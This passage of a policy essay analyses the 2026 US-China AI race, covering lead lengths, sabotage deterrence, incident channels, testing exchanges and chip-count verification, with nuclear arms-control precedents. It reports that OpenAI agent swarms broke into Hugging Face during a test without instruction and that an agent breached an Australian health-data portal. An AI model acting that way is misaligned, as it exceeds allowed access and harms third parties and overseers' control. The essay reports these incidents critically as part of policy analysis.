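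The claim therefore works only if China slows down for some other reason, as Amodei wants it to. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that in his essay he asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop smuggling and the renting of chips abroad. Reuters' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* reports that he also wants talks with Beijing, and that he has called the possibility that China would refuse to slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal.

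### What a lead could be used for

A country in the lead could use the time to make AI safer, gain a military advantage or set terms for others. How much it could do depends on how fast AI is advancing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) calculate that if AI took over AI research and made it only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. At that speed, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and an eight-month lead almost seven years. METR's estimate for Anthropic in 2026 was a doubling of the pace, which would make the same leads equal to six and sixteen months.

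The best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier in December 2026. A company with that lead could use the time to test one model thoroughly and repair known faults. It could also let defenders fix their software before attackers have an equally strong model, as Google did for two weeks with Gemini 4 Argon. Three months is too short to invent and check a new method of controlling AI. The military gain would be mostly in hacking, because an attack program can be used as soon as it works, while other weapons have to be manufactured. The leader would have little bargaining power, since its rival could wait until it caught up.

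CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind the leading American models. That is enough time for the leader to study how one generation of models misbehaves and train the next one differently. The leader's much better odds of solving a hard task could matter a lot to an intelligence agency. They would matter less to an air force, because new aircraft take far longer than eight months to develop. The F-35 fighter entered service almost 14 years after Lockheed Martin won the contract. In eight months, the leader might persuade companies in many countries to adopt its security standards, but it probably couldn't persuade its rival to sign a treaty. The talks that produced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences took two and a half years.

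A two-year lead would be longer than any lag between the two countries since 2023. Amodei believes that a year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He did not believe this in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cheating. Two years would also be enough to put new drones and cyber defences into service. The leader would have the best chance of setting terms if its rival expected the gap to keep growing.

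The history of nuclear weapons is a discouraging precedent. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control but insisted on keeping its own bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal. American officials also overestimated how long their monopoly would last. In 1949, the year of the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in 1953.

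The leading country can use each month of its lead only once. Aschenbrenner suggested that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned, so it might not use the lead that way. A single American company also has a smaller lead than the country does, because its closest competitor is usually another American company. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told companies frightened by their own unreleased models to slow down without asking permission. A company that did so would lose ground to its American competitors first. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits together, which he says will need government support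 because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

### Decisive leads and sabotage

A lead of a few months probably justifies a race only if it is decisive. Aschenbrenner thought it could be, because a few months of automated research might take AI from roughly human level to far above it. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how such AI might leave an enemy unable to retaliate, either by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making a missile defence that works.

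The paper, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, does not conclude that the United States should race for this. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang had paid for the advertisement about winning "the AI war" only two months earlier.

1. A country close to superintelligence will either control it, and then be able to dominate its rivals, or lose control of it, and then endanger them.
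2. Its rivals' survival is at stake in both cases, so they will try to stop the project.
3. They have the means. They can bribe insiders to tamper with the training, have hackers quietly spoil it, attack the cooling or power supply, and in the last resort fire missiles at the data centre.
4. Protection is impractical. Building a data centre deep underground takes three to five times as long and would push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.
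5. Governments that understand this will not try for a monopoly.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, argues that rival states would sabotage any country's attempt to dominate AI. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. If the paper is right, no country can reach a decisive lead without interference, and slowing down gives up much less than it seems to.

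Critics doubt both that rivals would attack and that attacks would be enough. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, and the balance would become dangerously unstable.

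Parallel development makes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) harder to apply, because MAIM works best against one large project in one place, such as the "Manhattan Project" for AI that a commission advising Congress recommended in 2024. Many companies train models in many data centres, and a run that leads to superintelligence might look much like a commercial one. Sabotage could delay one company, but it could not stop others from using a published method. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that governments would have to work out what would justify sabotage.

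In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue against a race to superintelligence using the racers' own assumptions. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments understand this. But they argue that it can be decisive only if it arrives suddenly, because gradual progress would give others time to keep up or interfere. Sudden progress also makes loss of control most likely, since safety methods would have to keep up with it.

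The racing country would also face either theft or attack. If foreign spies can steal its research, the rival keeps pace. If they cannot, the rival's remaining option is to attack before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing either. The racing country might hide its project, but the electricity, chips and researchers involved are hard to hide. Or the rival might think it can win, but then the race is too close for either country to have time for safety.

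This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a decisive lead, but as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, it does not answer the more modest case for staying ahead in technology generally. Their conclusion that both governments would prefer mutual restraint, as in a stag hunt, also depends on both seeing the danger. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive attack less likely and carelessness more likely.

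No evidence yet shows that a lead of months can be decisive. METR's finding that AI speeds up research is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but doubling the speed of research is far less than such a lead would require to be decisive.

### Whether the dangers of speed are smaller

Some defenders of this premise think the dangers are slight. Trump told a conference in September that robots would not take over the world, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has called the risks overblown. Others think the dangers are large but that losing the race would be worse. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this view to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that it could lead officials to accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of AI.

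Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a rational government could decide to build superintelligence despite the risk. Suppose the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, it will build, since 10% is less than 20%.

The result changes if the two outcomes are not equally bad. Let loss of control be *k* times as bad as Chinese dominance, and suppose a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of losing control. Building then has an expected loss of 0.1*k*, and holding back has one of

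0.2 × (0.1*k* + 0.9) = 0.02*k* + 0.18

Even on these figures, holding back is better if *k* is above 2.25, meaning that human extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. The 20% chance also assumes that American restraint would not make China any more restrained. If it lowered that chance below 10%, holding back would be better even at *k* = 1. Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who led the atomic bomb project, in effect put *k* very high. He said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, and he would not tolerate more than three chances in a million that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

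Rendall and colleagues add that a country that races may still lose the race, start a war, or lose control of what it builds. Amodei worries about control partly because a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The break-in is solid evidence that developers do not fully control their current systems, but the larger attack is a forecast.

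Abiri challenges the premise differently, by doubting that safety rules slow development much. If testing takes two weeks, dropping it saves only two weeks. He cites companies that say good governance streamlines their work, and studies of environmental rules that found small effects on competitiveness. Neither is much evidence about frontier AI, where some precautions take months. OpenAI used much of the seven months between GPT-4's pretraining and its release to make the model safer. In 2026 a delay of that length could erase the American lead over China.

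Evidence can show that some precautions impose little burden while others impose more, and that current systems sometimes escape control. But it cannot yet show how likely a catastrophe is, and it cannot determine the value of *k*.

### The same argument in China

Chinese leaders and state media make the same argument about the United States. According to Abiri, Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was the strategic height for which major powers compete. Before its 2023 regulations on generative AI took effect, the Chinese government dropped a plan to license every service in advance, but it kept the controls on political content.

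China has good evidence for the premise that the other side will go ahead regardless, because Trump has said he will. It also has reasons to fear an American lead. The United States has cut off its supply of advanced chips, and in 2024 Amodei wrote that democracies with superior AI might achieve an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and China's Communist Party treats that collapse as a warning.

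The *Global Times*, which belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, called Amodei's 2026 essay a "Cold War playbook". According to ABC Color, it accused him of wanting to choke off China's development first, to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown. Aschenbrenner proposed something close to this in 2024, when he wrote that the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The accusation is less fair to Amodei, who wrote that his steps need not happen in strict order, though he did ask for tighter chip controls at the same time. Chinese experts quoted by Qi went further, saying that Americans who want to slow down and those who don't are both trying to contain China. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was milder. According to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), he called for an open and constructive approach and said that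 spreading fear and "malicious" competition would only hinder global governance.

The Chinese version does not usually play down the danger. The *Global Times*, for example, argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Because China is behind, a pause at today's levels would preserve the American lead, so Beijing has more reason than Washington to refuse one. But a Chinese slowdown would seldom change who is first, so the premise that slowing down hands over the lead is weaker for China.

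Each country's use of this argument also gives the other evidence for it. When Trump refuses to slow down, officials in Beijing can conclude that the United States will go ahead whatever China does. Officials in Washington can conclude the same about China when a Chinese party newspaper calls a slowdown a trap.

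## What parallel development means for agreements between the two countries

Governments that distrust each other can still make an agreement if each gains from keeping it and can notice in time when the other breaks it. The short lag between the United States and China makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

### How a short lag changes the bargain

Countries that build similar systems within months of each other face the same dangers at about the same time. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Chinese officials at first treated the model's hacking ability as American hype or as a pretext for denying China access to it. Then they began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves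 while Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems stayed exposed. By summer, Chinese companies were publishing the weights of capable hacking models, which criminals could use against either country.

A short lag also means the leader gives up less by agreeing to restraint. If China would catch up in three months anyway, the United States would lose only three months of advantage under an agreement that lets China draw level. A president who believes the lead is 18 months will think the same agreement gives up 18 months. In September 2026 President Trump put the lead at 12 to 18 months, while most measurements that year were four to eight months.

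Cheating brings an advantage sooner when the two sides are close. If both agree to a pause and a follower three months behind secretly continues development, it might catch up in about three months, while a follower two years behind would have to hide its work for much longer. Inspectors therefore have to catch a violation in less time than the lag, which in 2026 meant weeks or a few months.

The number of capable companies is another obstacle. If each company has a 95% chance of keeping to an agreement for its whole term, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 86% with three companies and 46% with 15. The real chances are probably better, because governments can punish companies that break the rules. An agreement that binds only the two or three leaders would be easier to keep, but it would leave out many Chinese laboratories close behind them.

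No agreement can recall open weights, so limits on them can apply only to future models. If the two governments find a published model dangerous, they can still cooperate on defence, for example by warning hospitals and banks about the weaknesses it could be used to exploit.

A country that is close behind may also prefer to keep competing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. He thought relations between the two countries might not allow much more than the modest results of the September summit.

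### The official record

| Date | Place | Result on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | Exchange of views on risks | Separate statements |
| November 2024 | Lima | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts of the meeting |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Plan for government talks on AI | Chinese announcement, American remarks |
| September 2026 | Washington | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Both governments' summit statements |
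| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's remarks on television |

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and announced no projects. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to export controls on chips. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that the meeting failed because Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks while Beijing sent diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted.

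In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this but did not define control or provide for checks. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the understanding to the Geneva talks, which is plausible. Neither country was proposing to let a machine launch its missiles, however, so neither gave up much by making the promise. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for almost two years.

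Trump visited Xi in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the two had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced it by then, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that they were hard to set up while the two countries were competing. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18.

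The first talks took place in September, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, as part of a round of trade negotiations. China's *National Business Daily* reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led them. After the summit, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

The American and Chinese texts were nearly the same, as the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show, but the American one promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese one "in" November. The White House also reported that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese text kept "AI". Neither text defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*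 that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Trump explained the next day why he would go no further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that China wanted to stop American progress and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Being ahead is a reason to keep models and methods secret, but it does not apply to the incident channel he had just accepted.

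Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reports that no written statement after the talks included this. In his published remarks, as given by Global Times (2026), Xi called for AI to always remain under human control but did not mention military decisions.

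Bessent's two phrases differ in what they would require. Under "any military decisions", a human would have to give approval before an air-defence system could shoot down a missile. Under "major military actions", a commander could start an operation and let software choose the targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments have not explained what counts as major, how much a human must do or how anyone would monitor compliance. The Lima understanding was narrower, but both governments had at least written it down.

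It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. Taiwan's *United Daily News* reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, but no public account of it had appeared by 5 December. The two governments may have postponed the meeting or held it quietly, though they reported other meetings quickly. China's commerce ministry announced September's AI talks within days and described a meeting on farm trade, held on 23 and 24 November, the next day (Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*).

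### What each government wants

China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules, with bilateral talks alongside it. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated this in September, when a reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington was enough. Beijing also wants chip restrictions lifted. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, has called for a "race to the top" on safety. These positions suit a country that is behind in AI and can expect support from developing countries at the UN. They are also consistent with China's domestic policy, which requires companies to register chatbots with the government before offering them to the public.

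The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments by companies and a short list of risks to discuss with China. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". After the summit he told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The two statements are consistent if he means rules that each country makes for itself after consulting the other. Washington's approach protects the American lead, but a narrow agenda is also easier to agree on than a worldwide system of rules.

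The governments disagree most about chips. Beijing treats export controls as part of discussions on AI safety, while Washington treats them as a separate issue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced its rule on remote access to chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Singer argues that Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety promises. The case for refusing is that delivered chips are hard to take back, while a government can drop a promise at any time. China can reply that it has little reason to accept limits from a rival that is also trying to hold back its industry.

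The two countries share an interest in keeping powerful models away from criminals and in preventing accidents. Chinese officials have the same reason as Bessent to fear that terrorists will get these models, and in October Beijing proposed export controls on its own most powerful ones. Both countries also accept human control as a principle. China has sometimes promised less than the United States on military AI in general. At a conference in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding plan for responsible military use of AI, but China did not.

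### Talks among scientists

Researchers kept talking during the two-year gap. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in October 2023 and brought together scientists such as Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines that would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval, helping design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own or deceiving their designers. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, they discussed how governments could verify such limits. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a separate dialogue on military AI since 2019.

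These statements are not binding, and the red lines are hard to apply. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being instructed to, but it is unclear whether this crossed the red line on cyberattacks, because the scientists never specified how serious the damage had to be.

The informal talks are more useful for working out details before officials meet. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic. Her proposals, listed in AI Safety in China, include exchanges on testing, joint or parallel exercises and common definitions. She warns that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai says China would not simply accept tests and rules written in the United States, a view Chinese officials would probably share.

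### What rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses possible joint projects by the risk that they would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. It concludes that two areas may be suitable for cooperation: methods for verifying claims about AI systems, and shared protocols, such as agreed procedures for responding to an incident. Joint testing for dangerous abilities carries more risk, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains information about building it.

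Parallel development lowers some of these risks, since a country loses nothing by sharing what its rival already knows. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's. If both countries can already run such tests, comparing their methods reveals little to either.

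Any talks reveal something about what each side knows and fears. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials see this as a benefit because Washington learns about Beijing's advances and weaknesses. Beijing can also learn about Washington's advances and weaknesses.

### Incident alerts

Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger for an alert would be an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer alerts and less warning, but it would also reveal less and be less likely to overwhelm officials with minor cases.

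A government has to know about an incident before it can warn another government. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health-data portal, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Triolo therefore thinks the United States and China both need domestic rules that make large companies report serious incidents.

An example shows how much depends on this. Suppose an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital, and Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington did it on purpose. Suppose also that Washington reports 90% of accidents and, after a deliberate attack, falsely reports an accident half the time. If Washington sends an alert, the probability of a deliberate attack is

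0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 19%

If it sends none, the probability is

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 68%

Suppose companies tell Washington about only half of their accidents, so that Washington reports 45% of them. The probability of an attack is then 32% after an alert and 28% after silence, so Beijing learns almost nothing. A channel without domestic reporting could even do harm if Beijing wrongly assumed that the reporting worked and took silence as a sign of guilt.

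A country that sends an alert reveals to its rival that a model can do a certain thing and that its developer failed to stop it. The alert may also expose a weakness in the victim's computers. The sender can leave out most of this by giving only the time, the systems affected and a way to stop the attack. The victim will usually discover the breach anyway, so the sender mainly gives up the chance to hide its own part in it.

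The AI channel is also useful only if both countries answer calls on it. Their defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. The AI channel will help most if technical staff run it and use it for routine matters, so that making or answering a call does not become a political decision.

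### Testing methods

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Singer suggests starting with how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave. He would not share the prompts that get models to disclose sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

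Exact test questions are also poorly suited to sharing, because a company could train its model on them and the model would pass without being any safer. The governments could instead share how to design a test, how many attempts to give a model and which tools to let it use. These details matter because a model that fails a hacking test in five attempts may succeed in 50. Results are more sensitive than procedures, since a list of the tasks a new model can do shows a rival how much it must improve to catch up.

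Each side would also want to check the other's results. American agencies can already do this with many Chinese models by downloading the weights and running the tests on their own computers, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Chinese officials cannot do the same with closed American models. An agreement could let them watch a test on American servers or name a third country to run it, but American companies would worry that the observers or testers were collecting answers for distillation. Although open weights make an agreement harder to enforce after a model is released, they make it easier to check compliance before the next release.

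Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine *Caixin* on 24 November, proposes that the dialogue next address what developers must do before releasing a system. The two governments could compare these requirements without sharing technology, and each could then impose them on its own companies. Each government would still have to trust the other to enforce them.

### Limits on large training runs

The most ambitious proposal is a limit on the size of training runs, which inspectors would check by counting chips. If Nvidia's H100 chips achieve 40% of their rated speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours.

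| Number of chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 758, the limit in the remote-access rule | 10½ years |
| 10,000 | 9½ months |
| 32,000 | 3 months |
| 100,000 | 4 weeks |

An inspector who knows that a site has 758 such chips can therefore conclude that nobody there can finish a run of this size in any useful time. Larger sites are harder to check, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that chips keep records of the weights they hold during training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare their records with the company's declarations.

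If a share *f* of the chips worked on a forbidden run, the chance that a sample of *s* chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)ˢ

If a training run uses a tenth of a site's chips, inspectors who check a random sample of 30 have a 96% chance of catching it. If it uses one in a hundred, they need to check about 300 for a similar chance. These sample sizes are enough even at a very large site.

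Sampling does not help with chips that inspectors don't know about. Suppose a country has two million chips and inspectors can account for 95% of them. The missing 100,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in four weeks. The signs that Chinese models used Blackwell chips suggest that current records may cover less than 95%. A reliable count would have to start at the factories. This is easier because few companies make advanced AI chips, but Chinese chipmakers would have to share their production records too.

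The limit would also need constant adjustment. If better methods continue to cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, then after two years a developer could stay below 10²⁶ operations and still train a model that would have taken nine times as much compute at the start. The limit may already be too high. By the larger figures in Unemployment Labs' estimate, Kimi K3's final run took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. A lower limit would cover K3 but would require inspections at many more sites. Reinforcement learning and distillation need far fewer chips than pretraining, so a large part of a model's later improvement would fall below either limit.

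Of the three measures, counting chips and checking their use would reveal the most. A full count would show each country the other's total computing power and the location of its data centres, which are also targets for sabotage. Checking what the chips are doing could expose a model's design. A partial solution is for companies to give inspectors hashes of their records during training. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, but nobody can use it to reconstruct the file. The company could then show inspectors the records behind a few hashes, chosen at random, in a secure room.

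Each country would also have to trust the recording device. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip it sold in China, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips report their location. An American-designed chip that reports to inspectors would raise the same suspicion. This gives engineers from both countries a reason to build the verification tools together, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest, and to start years before any government wants to use them.

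### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is the usual evidence that rivals can limit a dangerous technology. Some of their agreements were made when one side was far ahead. The two countries set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and that August they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not need inspectors because other countries could detect most of the banned explosions from a distance. It left out underground tests because the Americans wanted more on-site inspections than the Soviets would allow.

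Limits on the weapons themselves took longer. In January 1964, when the United States had a large lead in long-range missiles, President Johnson proposed that both sides freeze their numbers. The Soviet Union refused, and agreed to limits only in 1972, when it had caught up. On this precedent, China will resist a freeze while it is behind, even if it shares the fear of losing control of AI. A small, stable lag is closer to 1972 than to 1964, but only if both governments see it that way, which Trump does not.

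The 1972 agreements also depended on satellite counts, so negotiators limited missile silos and submarines rather than warheads, which were easy to hide. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it cannot tell whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers. Chips are more like uranium, which has civilian uses and which International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors count and weigh. But highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, while the chips used for a forbidden training run can also run a legitimate business. Anyone with a trained model's file can also copy it, which is not true of a bomb.

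The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer comparison in this respect, but a worse precedent. It bans the development of biological weapons but has no inspections, because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

A better precedent is the sharing of safety measures. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks that prevent their use without a code. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech without revealing the wiring, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt it. In the 1990s, according to The New York Times, Washington refused to give China the technology itself for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. AI developers could follow McNaughton's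 example by sharing safety findings without saying how they train their best models.

Non-proliferation also resembles what the two governments say they want now. The Americans and Soviets cooperated on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while enlarging their own arsenals, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Bessent's plan to keep powerful models from terrorists has the same logic, but it conflicts with publishing strong open-weight models, which companies in both countries want to keep doing.

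Cold War negotiators also had much more time. Missiles stayed in service for decades, so a treaty could take two and a half years to negotiate and still cover the weapons in use. Between the Beijing summit in May 2026 and the Shenzhen summit in November, the two governments held one known round of AI talks, while Moonshot alone released two generations of its best model. An agreement that named particular models or set a fixed limit on training operations would be out of date before the two countries signed it. The 1972 missile-defence treaty set up a standing commission of officials, who met at least twice a year to settle disputes and consider changes. A limit on AI training would need a similar body that could change the limit and met every few weeks.
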